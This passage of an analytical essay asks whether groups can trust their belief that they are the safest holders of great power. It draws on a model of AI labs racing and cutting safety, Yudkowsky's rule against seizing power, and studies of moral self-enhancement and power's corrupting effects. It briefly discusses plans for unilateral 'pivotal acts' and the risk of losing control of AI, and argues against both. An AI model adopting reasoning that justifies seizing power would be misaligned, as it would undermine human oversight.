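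Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But as one of *n* teams, it has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely without helping it win. The teams stop cutting when the gain and loss balance, at *s* = *μ* / (*en*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − *μ* / (*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*.

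When *μ* is 1, two teams that each think a rival's success would be half as bad as a disaster take full precautions, and the risk is zero. If a third team with the same opinion joins, perhaps because it doesn't trust the other two, the risk rises to 33 percent. If there are still two teams but each comes to think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, the risk rises to 50 percent. This last increase can happen just because the teams think worse of each other, even if neither becomes less benevolent, and a team that overrates its own goodness will probably think worse of its rival.

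Better information can increase the risk. When two teams have the greatest enmity the model allows, letting both see how capable each of them is raises the risk from 50 percent to 67 percent, because the leader cuts safety when it sees a rival close behind. The model leaves out a lot, including laws, agreements and any real difference in the teams' benevolence. In one version, where each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can even reduce the risk. The model is therefore better evidence that an extra well-meaning competitor can be dangerous than it is of the size of that danger.

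More recent work disagrees about how strong the pressure to race is. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two sides race however large the possible catastrophe is. Both would suffer it, so it doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too.

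This last argument also weakens the premise that someone will hold the power. A group's own conduct helps to make that premise true, though the group usually treats it as a forecast about other people. People who distrusted the existing AI companies have founded new ones, and the older companies can point to them as proof that stopping would be useless. Those able to act do sometimes stop. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing. A pause among AI companies or governments would be harder to keep, because the microbiologists gave up only some months of research, while a company or government would be giving up the chance to prevent a rival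 from ruling it.

### A rule against seizing power

If people can't trust their own reasoning when they conclude that they should hold power, they may do better to follow a rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008): "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe." He based it on the case of a revolutionary who sincerely expects to rule for everyone's benefit and then doesn't. If evolution has built people this way, he argued, they are "running on corrupted hardware", and their feeling that seizing power is righteous may be poor evidence that it is, since they would have that feeling either way.

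Yudkowsky argued that a rule worded to forbid seizing power when it *seems* beneficial would not stop anyone, because people would reply that in their case it really *would* be beneficial. The person judging cannot tell the two apart, so the rule has to apply even when he is convinced that seizing power would do good.

Yet Yudkowsky defended the rule against seizing power by its consequences. Suppose a group is convinced on 100 occasions that it should seize power, and is right on 30 of them. If it does as much good when right as harm when wrong, always seizing power does more harm than good, by 70 to 30. Seizing power only on the 30 good occasions would be better still, but the group would have to identify them with the same judgement that was wrong about the other 70. The rule would fail if the average good done when the group was right were more than 7/3 times the average harm done when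 it was wrong, and groups that expect to save humanity often think the good is that large.

He also limited the rule to humans. He thought power would not corrupt a well-designed AI, because the tendency to be corrupted is a specific product of human evolution and would not appear in software by accident. Commenters on the essay questioned this. One asked whether competition might reward corrupt behaviour in any kind of agent, and another pointed out that the humans writing the software would have the same flaws. A third thought the rule was valuable partly because the consequences of drastic acts are hard to predict, in which case even an incorruptible ruler would need a similar rule.

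An obvious objection to always refusing power is that this leaves it to people with no scruples. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, one third of the winners stayed benevolent. If half of the benevolent candidates withdraw on principle and nobody else does, that share falls to one fifth. The share doesn't change if both kinds of candidate withdraw at the same rate. The objection is therefore strongest when benevolent candidates are more likely than others to follow the rule, as they may well be.

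But Yudkowsky's rule forbids only *cheating* to seize power. A scrupulous person can still accept power or compete for it, for example by standing for election, and can also work to limit whatever power the winner gets. Founding a company and raising money for it isn't cheating either, so the rule doesn't apply to most of the selection reasoning in the AI industry. It does rule out plans to shut down competitors by unlawful force. Critch opposed making such plans, and wrote in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that successful AI labs fortunately did not seem to favour them.

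### If everyone is corruptible, why not us?

Defenders of selection reasoning can use suspicion of power to support their own case. If power corrupts everyone, they say, it will corrupt our rivals too, and we at least know about the danger. So we would be no worse than whoever else held it, and perhaps a little better.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only the group in question is corruptible. But if everyone is equally corruptible, *g* in the formula is zero, so the group gains nothing by displacing a rival, and any race risk makes competing a mistake. Knowing that power corrupts might make a group slightly safer, but its rivals can know this too. The reply also assumes that someone will end up with the power. When George Washington gave up command of the army and later the presidency, he helped to establish that nobody would have absolute power, rather than handing it to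 a worse man.

Sometimes, though, the argument succeeds. Imagine a country where an armed faction that has already massacred prisoners is about to take the capital. A coalition of parties forms a six-month provisional government to keep the faction out. Foreign observers and hostile newspapers have confirmed the massacres, so the case against the rival doesn't rest on the coalition's opinion of itself. Because the faction was going to attack anyway, the coalition has hardly made the contest more dangerous. The courts and the army answer to a parliament that can dismiss the new ministers. Under these conditions, it would be perverse for the coalition to refuse office on the grounds that power corrupts.

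The ministers' own goodness matters less here than parliament's ability to remove them. Suppose a group has a 31 percent chance of staying benevolent, as in the Bayes example, and would do 10 units of good if it does and 10 units of harm if it doesn't. The expected result of giving it power is 3.1 − 6.9, a loss of 3.8. If others can remove it early enough to limit the harm to 2 units, the expected result is 3.1 − 1.4, a gain of 1.7, even though the group is no more trustworthy than before.

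The conditions are hardest to meet when the power is unprecedented. Nobody has a record of using it, so outsiders have little to check, and a rival's record with lesser powers is only a rough guide. A new competitor is likely to speed up the race unless it holds back, and holding back makes it less likely to win. A group that wins decisively may be able to ignore anyone who wants the power back. But a group that met the other conditions could still make a reasonable case for competing if it gave others the means to remove it. It would have to do this before it won, while they could still enforce the arrangement.

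## Surveys of how moral people think they are

In surveys, most people rate themselves as more moral than the average person. This tendency, called moral self-enhancement, could lead each of several rival groups to believe it is the safest one to hold a particular power, even if having power did not change its members' opinions of themselves.

### How much of the gap people can justify

Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, gave people recruited online a list of 30 traits. Ten concerned morality, ten competence and ten sociability, and half of each ten were undesirable. Participants rated how well each trait described themselves and how well it described the average person, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so). They also rated how desirable each trait was. These are some of the average ratings from 288 people:

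| Trait | Self | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 6.10 | 4.30 |
| Honest | 5.93 | 4.44 |
| Prejudiced | 2.12 | 3.78 |
| Competent | 5.89 | 4.49 |
| Warm | 5.13 | 4.48 |
| Sociable | 4.31 | 4.99 |

On average, participants described themselves more favourably than other people on every trait except being sociable.

Part of this gap is reasonable, because people know far more about themselves than about strangers. Someone unsure about strangers should guess nearer the middle of the scale, so a trustworthy woman can sensibly give herself a 6 and the average person something lower. The more people's descriptions of themselves vary, the less she can infer about others from her own, and the larger the gap can reasonably be. If nearly everyone describes themselves as she does, she should rate the average person almost as highly as herself.

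Tappin and McKay used this idea to divide the gap into a defensible and an indefensible part. For moral traits, the calculation went as follows:

1. They measured how steeply ratings rose with a trait's desirability. For each extra point of desirability, people's ratings of themselves rose by 0.76 points and their ratings of the average person by only 0.21, a gap of 0.55.
2. They measured how well one person's self-ratings predicted everyone's average self-ratings. The typical figure was 0.85, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together point for point.
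3. They worked backwards from the rating of the average person to the self-rating that would have justified it. Dividing 0.21 by 0.85 gives about 0.25.
4. The step from 0.21 to 0.25 is the defensible part of the gap. The rest, from 0.25 up to 0.76, is indefensible.

People could justify less than a tenth of the gap between how moral they rated themselves and how moral they rated others. They could justify a slightly larger share for competence, 0.07 of a gap of 0.49. For sociability, they could justify the whole gap because people differed so much from one another.

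The main analysis covered 270 people and left out those whose answers never varied, because the method can't use such answers. Ninety percent of the 270 rated their own morality more favourably than the calculation could justify, compared with 81 percent for competence. For sociability the figure was 50 percent, as would be expected if people overrated and underrated themselves equally often.

Almost everyone claims to be moral, which sets morality apart from other traits. Someone who knows she is honest has some evidence that people in general are honest, but participants made little use of such evidence. They described their own morality in more similar ways than their competence, yet they were no more likely to assume that others shared their moral traits than that others shared their competence.

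This benchmark, however, consists of other people's opinions of themselves, not anyone's conduct. The typical participant rated herself about 6.1 for trustworthiness and the average person 4.3, but the other participants also rated themselves about 6.1. She may have overrated herself, underrated everyone else, or both. Tappin and McKay point out that underrating strangers can be prudent, since trusting a cheat may do more harm than distrusting an honest person. Which error she made hardly matters for selection reasoning, because a group will overestimate its advantage over its rivals whether it overrates itself or underrates them.

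### Could most people really be better than average?

More than half of a population can be better than average if a few people are very bad. If nine people in ten tell one lie a month and the tenth tells 101, the average is 11 lies, and 90 percent of people are more honest than average. So someone who rates herself above average may be right.

Most people can be above the mean, but no more than half can be above the median, so researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking people what percentage of others they equal or surpass. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples that used this and other methods, covering more than 950,000 people and both moral and non-moral characteristics. Across all methods, people rated themselves above average by 0.78 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve,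 about 78 percent of people would have rated themselves above average. Studies that asked for percentages found a smaller effect of 0.62. If journals had very strongly favoured positive results, that effect might fall to 0.21, and the overall effect would fall to 0.50.

People seem to believe the ratings they give themselves. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people bet money that they would outrank others on objective tests, and experiments in which paying people for accuracy did not remove the bias.

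The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51). In seven samples that compared easy abilities with hard ones, people placed themselves well above average on the easy ones but 0.52 standard deviations below average on the hard ones. The difficulty of governing may therefore humble a group that expects to govern well because it is clever. Being good probably seems easier, since anyone can think of times when they were kind. A group might sincerely call its task almost impossibly hard and still have no doubt about its own good intentions.

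The effect also varies by culture. In 11 samples that allowed a direct comparison, it was 0.98 for European Americans and 0.40 for East Asians. Three of these samples also measured different kinds of traits separately. In those, East Asians rated themselves much less favourably than European Americans did on traits such as independence, but about equally favourably on traits such as loyalty and cooperation. Three samples are few, but they suggest that people can be modest about their talents without being modest about their virtues.

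Another way to meet the objection is to survey people who are unlikely to be better than average. In *Behind bars but above the bar*, Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014) asked prisoners to compare themselves with other people on nine traits. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*, the 85 inmates were aged 18 to 34, most were in jail for violence or robbery, and they answered anonymously. They rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits and above the average person outside on eight, including morality, kindness, honesty and trustworthiness. On the ninth, being law-abiding, they rated themselves equal to people outside.

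Prisoners may be no worse than other people on some of these traits. In *Altruism Behind Bars*, Gummerum and Hanoch (2012) had 50 male inmates and 50 other people of similar age play a game that measures how much people share. The inmates behaved more altruistically and scored higher on empathy. Perhaps some prisoners who call themselves generous are right. The rating for being law-abiding is harder to defend, since courts had convicted them all. Their convictions probably stopped them from claiming to be more law-abiding than average, but they still didn't rate themselves below average. A group that has never held great power has no comparable record to lower its opinion of how it would use that power.

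Prisoners also judged one another more kindly than outsiders did. *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2020) compared 85 male prisoners, mostly convicted of sexual offences, with 67 men living in the same area. The prisoners were more likely than the local men to deny that the average prisoner was guilty, was to blame or had intended the crime, and they thought him less likely to reoffend. Yet prisoners tended to see their own crimes as less planned and less in character than the average prisoner's.

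This loyalty is limited, and prisoners may know things about one another that outsiders don't. But it suggests that a member of a powerful group could misjudge the group's goodness by excusing colleagues whom an outsider would blame, and by thinking himself better still. Asking members to vouch for each other would not correct either error.

### Denying the bias after reading about it

People tend to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. Pronin, Lin and Ross named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances, applied to themselves and to the average American. On a 9-point scale, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students in the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead, and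 the gap was smaller, 5.05 against 5.85. This second group did not rate themselves less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking, which are hard to overlook in oneself.

Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people would admit a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 students to compare themselves with the average Stanford student on six traits, including selfishness, deceptiveness and consideration for others. Overall, 79 (87 percent) rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this, and the researchers asked how objective measures would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 said they had rated themselves too favourably. Most of the rest stood by their ratings, and 13 percent of the 79 said they had been too modest.

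Some of those who stood by their ratings were presumably right. But if no more than half of the 91 students were above average, at least 34 of the 79 were mistaken, and only 19 admitted to any bias. Those 19 were not necessarily among the mistaken, since students humble enough to doubt their ratings may have had less reason to doubt them than the others did.

In another experiment, pairs of students took what they believed was a test of social intelligence. The researchers told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that he or she had done well, and told the other the opposite. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student who had "succeeded" thought more highly of the test than the one who had "failed". All the students then read about self-serving bias and rated, out of 7, how much their own score and their partner's had influenced each person's opinion of the test. The successful students in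 those 15 pairs gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The unsuccessful students saw almost as much influence on themselves as on their partners. Fifteen pairs are too few to establish much about winners and losers, but the pattern would be worrying among people who had just won a contest for power, because they would put the losers' complaints down to having lost and think their own satisfaction objective.

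Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to people's trust in introspection. They look inward for signs of bias, although bias mostly operates outside consciousness, and take the lack of signs as proof that they are unbiased. They also believe they see the world as it is, so they suspect anyone who disagrees with them of bias. A group that discusses the danger of self-flattery may therefore become more confident, because its members looked for bias in themselves and found none. A description of the bias was not enough for most of the Stanford students, but other procedures may work better than a warning alone.

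### Whether people who feel morally superior behave better

These ratings would be more reassuring if the people who felt most morally superior also behaved best. In *Investigating the relationship between self-perceived moral superiority and moral behavior*, Tappin and McKay looked for this link in two studies of more than 800 people each. In the first, players could send any part of 20 cents to an anonymous partner, who received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. In the second, one player decided how to divide 30 cents with another, who had no say.

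Feeling morally superior did not predict how much money people sent, how much they returned, or how fairly they divided it. People who rated themselves as highly moral, regardless of how they rated others, were slightly more generous. The strongest correlation was 0.15, for money returned, so moral self-ratings accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in how much people returned.

Tappin and McKay think that two influences cancelled each other out. People who rated their own morality highly tended to give more, while people with a low opinion of others tended to give less. Feelings of superiority depended mainly on the low opinion of others. If this holds outside the laboratory, a leader's conviction that he is far better than his rivals mostly reflects his opinion of them. However, the stakes were only a few cents, and researchers disagree about how well such games predict behaviour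 in ordinary life.

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, tried to make people feel morally superior. In the largest of their three experiments, they told about half of 607 participants that they had scored higher on morality than roughly nine in ten earlier participants, and told the rest that their score was about average. Participants then had to divide a five-minute task and a twenty-minute task between themselves and a stranger. They could take the short task, take the long one, or say they would flip a coin. Of those told they had scored higher, 51 percent chose the coin or the long task, compared with 43 percent of the others.

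The coin flip took place in private. By chance, about half of those who chose it should have won the short task, but 69 percent said they had. If they all flipped a coin, nearly two in five of those who lost must have lied. People told that they were morally superior were just as likely as the others to claim the short task. The false score had only slightly raised their opinion of themselves, so this is a weak test of what a strong sense of superiority would do. Still, the score improved only the choice that others could see. A group in power would be doing the equivalent if it kept only the promises that outsiders can check.

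Zell and colleagues excluded studies that asked people how they would behave, but they report that research's main finding that more people predict they would do the right thing than actually do it in the same situation. This is closer to a would-be ruler's mistake, because it compares predictions with conduct and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the average person. It also bears on constancy, since a promise to hand back great power is a prediction of this kind.

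### From ordinary people to powerful ones

The samples Zell and colleagues mention include students, professors, truck drivers, online workers and prisoners, but no heads of government or founders of dominant companies. *On being better than average in values* (2026) examines whether people also think they hold better values than others. For *The psychological mechanisms of the better-than-average effect*, Ding and Sugiura (2024) surveyed young Japanese adults. They noted that earlier research had found no personality or behavioural trait linked to feeling morally superior. If that is right, nobody yet knows how to identify in advance the few people who don't have this tendency.

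Powerful people might be less prone to overrating themselves, partly because they tend to be older. Zell and colleagues estimate that the general effect shrinks from 0.88 at age 20 to 0.44 at age 70. Newspapers and opponents also tell politicians about their faults more often than friends tell private citizens. But Tappin and McKay cite earlier research in which the gap stayed large throughout life for moral traits, though not for some other traits. Leaders can also dismiss hostile coverage by blaming the newspaper owners' bias, much as the successful students dismissed their partners' complaints.

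*On being better than average in values* reports that self-enhancement is strongest for moral and personally important attributes. A would-be ruler's benevolence is usually both, so it would be surprising if powerful groups had no moral self-enhancement at all. Tappin and McKay found it in all but a tenth of the people they studied, so a group that believes it has none is claiming to resemble that tenth.

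## Experiments that give people power

Those surveys can't show whether power adds to an error that nearly everyone already makes. Experimenters can test this by giving power to randomly chosen people.

Power could make people overrate themselves more either by raising their opinion of themselves or by making them behave worse while that opinion stays the same. A group would find the second harder to notice, since its members would feel no different.

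### Remembering a time of power

The simplest method is to ask some people to write about a time when they had power over someone else, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Researchers assume the memory brings back the feeling. *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) used reminders of power to study how well people take other people's point of view. In one experiment, participants drew a letter E on their foreheads. Those reminded of having power were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them.

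In another experiment, 42 students imagined a terrible meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. In the scenario, the colleague then emailed the friend that it had been "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way to tell. The students rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend. Those who had recalled having power gave an average rating of 3.74, compared with 4.84 for the others, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. The first group seemed to forget that the friend didn't know the meal had been terrible.

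The effect disappeared when *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with a much larger sample of 2,969 people. The two groups' averages were 3.75 and 3.80, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the forehead experiment in person and online. Only the American online sample leaned in the expected direction, and the combined result was compatible with no effect. These experiments therefore no longer give much reason to believe that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view, which would have helped explain why rulers fail to notice the harm they do.

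Nathanael Fast, a psychologist who studies power in organisations, has looked at confidence instead. In 2009 he and his colleagues argued that power gives people an illusion of control over events they can't influence, such as the roll of a die. Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Power and overconfident decision making*, report five experiments in which people who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. Three of the five relied on recalled power, but one measured the power people had at work and another assigned them to roles with high or low power, so the result doesn't depend entirely on a method that has failed elsewhere. A test as large as the one by Ebersole and colleagues would make it more convincing. If the result holds up, it would show that power makes people too sure of their judgement, but not that it makes them care less about others.

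Recalling power also differs from having it. Participants may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly, and they have nobody to exploit. *Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2013) defines power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will, and writing an essay about last summer's job gives a participant neither.

### Power over other people's money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave some Swiss business students control over others' earnings. In their first experiment, they randomly chose 162 of the 478 participants as leaders. The followers sat in the same room but had no say, and nobody knew who was paired with whom. A leader could keep a default division of the money, give up a little to help her followers, or take more for herself. Whenever she took 5 points, her followers lost 6 between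 them.

Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which let them take three times as much as the ordinary selfish one. These are the estimated chances that a leader made a selfish choice:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do before anyone knew who would lead. Of 270 people, 81 percent endorsed the default, which gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70. Another 16 percent favored an equal split of 90 each, and only 3 percent favored the selfish option. The researchers announced these results to everyone, so the leaders knew what others expected of them.

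The 168 leaders included in the analysis then made 15 decisions each. Conditions stayed the same for 96 of them. The other 72 gained two more followers after the fifth decision and the very selfish option after the tenth. Excluding the few who had endorsed selfishness in the poll, 44 of the 94 leaders without extra power never chose selfishly in the last ten decisions, compared with 13 of the 67 with extra power.

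Of the leaders without extra power, 53 percent broke their own standard at least once, compared with 81 percent of those with it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about two-thirds of the leaders who lapsed with extra power would have lapsed without it, when they had complete control over only one stranger's pay. This is some of the best laboratory evidence about constancy, but the poll asked what a leader *should* do, not what the students expected to do themselves. Some may have privately expected to break their standard, in which case their lapses don't show that they misjudged themselves.

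Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect of power with a model in which a leader weighs money against the discomfort of breaking a social rule. Her satisfaction is:

U = L + *l*x − *c*(*p*) × max(x − *n*, 0)

Here *L* is the money she starts with, *x* is how far she moves the division in her own favour, *l* is what she gains from each step, and *n* is the furthest that other people consider acceptable. Each step beyond *n* causes her discomfort *c*(*p*), which the model assumes is smaller when her power *p* is greater. She goes beyond *n* only if *l* is larger than *c*(*p*). In this model a larger sum alone doesn't make her more selfish, because her discomfort grows at the same rate as the money. If she does become more selfish, it is because power has weakened her conscience.

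But breaking a rule may feel about equally bad whether one takes a little or a lot, so a prize three times as large could tempt someone whose conscience hasn't changed. More followers also made selfishness easier to excuse. In the second experiment, a leader who took an extra 50 points reduced a lone follower's payoff by 60, but reduced the payoff of each of three followers by only 20. The experiments therefore show that people behave worse when they have more to gain and more people to take it from, but not whether their values change. That uncertainty may not matter much for a group predicting its own conduct, since great power also brings larger prizes and spreads the harm over more people.

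Several weeks before the second experiment, the students filled in a personality questionnaire. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that extra power affected them less. A group that cites its members' honest past may therefore misjudge how they will behave with more power, even if its account of the past is accurate.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) also reports that power over other people made participants more self-interested, including in situations outside the one where they held power. It suggests that power did this partly by weakening their principled moral reasoning, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that selfish behaviour increased. If so, people with power would be judging whether it had corrupted them with the same reasoning it had weakened, much as Kant feared.

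### Whether power raises people's opinion of themselves

Bendahan and colleagues recorded what leaders did, but a leader who takes too much may know that she is being greedy. Other researchers have measured self-opinion directly. *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?* (Georgesen and Harris, 1998) combined studies of performance evaluation and found that as people's power increased, they rated themselves more favourably and others less favourably. The size of these effects varied considerably with the methods used, and the ratings concerned job performance rather than benevolence. Still, lower ratings of others would widen the gap that selection reasoning relies on.

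Results on self-esteem are mixed. Fast and his colleagues found in 2009 that recalling a time when they had power raised people's self-esteem. But in two other experiments, from 1972 and 2007, people who received actual power over a group task thought no better of themselves than people who shared control equally.

Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, tested whether power makes people feel superior or merely entitled to special treatment. They told each of 206 participants that they had scored highest in their group on two leadership tests. Some then learned that they would be the "Boss", who would instruct the others, evaluate them and divide the group's pay. The rest expected an equal say and an equal share of the pay. While waiting for the group task, everyone answered questions about how they felt right then.

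The bosses did not rate themselves reliably more superior or more admirable than the others. Only those with high testosterone, a hormone associated with seeking dominance, felt more entitled, and even this result is shaky. The test of whether power affected people with high and low testosterone differently gave a p-value of .091, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9 percent of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5 percent, a threshold that a similar test of willingness to misuse power did meet, at .039. Yet *On power and its corrupting effects*, a review of the field, lists high testosterone as a factor that promotes narcissism in people with power, without mentioning that the result was weak. It also repeats the claim that standing in a powerful pose changes people's hormones, which later studies failed to confirm.

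The bosses in this experiment had hardly any power. They expected to give orders but never did, because the group task was a cover story, and they rated how powerful they felt at 63 out of 100, against 55 for the others. More power might have changed their opinion of themselves. So far, though, there is better laboratory evidence that power makes people act more selfishly than that it makes them think they are better people. A boss who feels entitled may take more than his share without changing his view of how decent he is.

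### The hypocrisy experiments

*Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) seems to fit the critics' claim best, but it is also one of the hardest studies to rely on. It reported that powerful people judge others more strictly and themselves more leniently. In the first experiment, 61 Dutch students recalled having or lacking power. Half then judged how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The other half rolled dice in private to decide how many lottery tickets they would get, and could lie about the result. Students who had recalled having power disapproved more of overstating expenses but claimed more tickets.

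In three further experiments, 172 students in all judged speeding, undeclared income and keeping an abandoned bicycle. Participants with power found these acts more acceptable when they imagined doing them themselves than when they imagined someone else doing them. A last experiment, with 105 students, added a condition in which people recalled power they felt they had not deserved. These people judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. This suggests that groups that believe their virtue entitles them to power would be the most prone to hypocrisy.

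Dutch investigators later found that Diederik Stapel, the second author, had fabricated data in other work. This doesn't show that anyone invented the data here, and Joris Lammers was the lead author. But readers can no longer accept the results on trust, and no one seems to have published an independent replication of the five experiments.

The statistics would be a reason for caution even without Stapel's involvement. Each group had only about 10 to 20 people. Tests of the overall pattern gave fairly strong results in four of the five experiments, but the comparisons showing the double standard in powerful participants had p-values from .02 to .06. A sizeable effect, tested on enough people, would usually produce several values far below that. Lammers and colleagues also took the comparison between judgements of oneself and others from earlier work on moral hypocrisy by Valdesolo and DeSteno.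 FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed 2024 attempt to repeat one of those earlier studies.

The wider research on cheating has similar problems. In *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research*, František Bartoš analysed 286 test results from 99 articles and estimated that few of the findings would replicate. Among 61 articles with more than one test result, 11 had results that looked too good to be true. The findings of the hypocrisy experiments may still prove right, but for now they provide almost no evidence that power makes people misjudge themselves.

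### What the combined results show

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies. The largest, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey et al., 2025), combined 813 samples with 269,534 participants. It tested a 2003 theory that power draws people's attention to rewards and frees them to act, while powerlessness makes them watchful and inhibited. The results supported the theory. Power affected the pursuit of rewards more than it affected caution, and it seemed to influence behaviour more through emotion than through thought.

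In a meta-analysis of 132 samples from 95 articles, Zhang and Wei (2023) found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning respect from others, behaved more ethically. This difference matters for groups that have both. An admired scientist may have behaved well for years partly because his colleagues' respect depended on it, and may wrongly expect to keep doing so once he can give orders.

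In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) looked only at how temporary feelings of power, like those created in experiments, affect helpful behaviour. Across 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 people, they found no significant overall effect. The effect varied with whether other people could see the behaviour and with the kind of appeal that prompted it. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025), which is about helpful acts that do not raise the helper's status, reports a positive effect, as its title indicates.

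These findings are compatible, because power could lead people to take more when there is something to take and to help more when they already want to help, with little effect on helping overall. But if journals mostly publish small experiments that happened to find an effect, the pooled average will be too large, however many experiments it includes. Some of the pooled studies also compare people who already had different amounts of power, so they can't separate the effects of power from differences in who acquires it.

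The result that has held up best is that people with real control over others' money take more of it as their power grows, though this rests on only a few experiments with students. Power plausibly makes people overconfident too, but this has been tested less thoroughly. The perspective-taking effect has little remaining support in the form that made it famous.

### Whether power corrupts people or reveals them

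Many psychologists think power frees people to act on traits they already had, and reject the idea that it corrupts. Tyler Sabey, who led the largest meta-analysis, compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there" (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Why power makes people bolder*, 2026). Sabey's review linked power to helping others and speaking up, and also to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. This view suggests choosing good people, or training them well, before giving them power.

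Some experiments support this view. Bendahan and colleagues cite work by DeCelles and others (2012) on moral identity, which is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. When they received power, people with a weak moral identity were more prone to act in their own interest. In similar work from 2001, power had different effects on people who focus on what they get in return and people who focus on others' needs. If these results hold, a group with strong moral commitments has some reason to think power will affect it less than most.

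If power only reveals character, then a measure of character taken beforehand should predict who will behave badly once they have power. Moral identity did predict this, but honesty did not protect the Swiss leaders. The questionnaire may well have missed the relevant trait, but nobody can use that trait to pick safe leaders until someone finds out how to measure it.

Removing the power would be another way to tell the two views apart. If power only lifts restraints, people should go back to their old conduct as soon as they lose it. If power changes people, some of the change should last. *Does power corrupt the mind?* reports that self-interest spread beyond the setting where people held power. This slightly favors the view that power changes people, but a spillover within one experiment doesn't show a lasting change in character.

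A third possibility comes from two experiments on cheating described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The researchers first had participants come up with thoughts for or against cheating. Power then made people with favourable thoughts cheat more and people with unfavourable thoughts cheat less. The researchers explain that power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking. This isn't quite the same as revealing character, because the researchers had prompted those thoughts shortly before.

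If that explanation is right, it applies to a group's belief in its own goodness. Members who thought "we are doing this for everyone" when they took power would become surer of it, whether or not it was true. Members who were worried about their motives when they took power might become more careful. The experiments were about cheating, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests how power could make people overrate their benevolence more without making them more selfish or conceited.

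A group can misjudge how it will behave with power even if power only reveals character. If a man has been fair mostly because it was prudent among equals, his prediction that he will be fair with power is wrong, whether power changes him or reveals what he was already like. Whether power changes or reveals character matters more for the choice of remedy. Choosing better people could solve much of the problem only if power reveals character and someone can judge people's characters in advance.

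### From an hour in a laboratory to years in office

The leaders in these experiments had power over one to three strangers for less than a morning. They were mostly students. In the Swiss experiments their average age was about 21, and the second Swiss experiment paid them about $59 on average. They were given power by lot or because of a made-up test score. People who hold great power have usually spent years pursuing it, and may be more ambitious or more skilled than the average student.

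Some of these differences suggest that real power would have a larger effect. In the second Swiss experiment, the estimated chance that a leader chose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent before any extra power to 25 percent with more followers and to 39 percent with the very selfish option. Among leaders without extra power, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent. The largest temptation came last, so temptation may explain the rise rather than the passage of time. But a ruler's temptations are far larger than $5, and he can take a little from each of a million people instead of 20 points from each of three.

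Other differences suggest a smaller effect outside the laboratory. The student leaders were anonymous, and their followers couldn't complain, resign or vote them out. Most presidents and chief executives act in front of journalists, courts and colleagues who remember their past actions. They also have time to learn from mistakes, and many care more about their reputation than a student cares about a game. But a leader with enough power to silence critics would be nearly as free from consequences as the students were.

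The experiments also measure the wrong kind of failure for many of these groups. Leaders in the laboratory fail by taking other people's money, and they usually know they are doing it. A revolutionary or a scientist may take nothing for himself and still force millions of people into a plan that harms them. To study that error, an experimenter would have to let participants decide what was good for other people, over those people's objections, and then wait several years to see whether the participants gave up that power.

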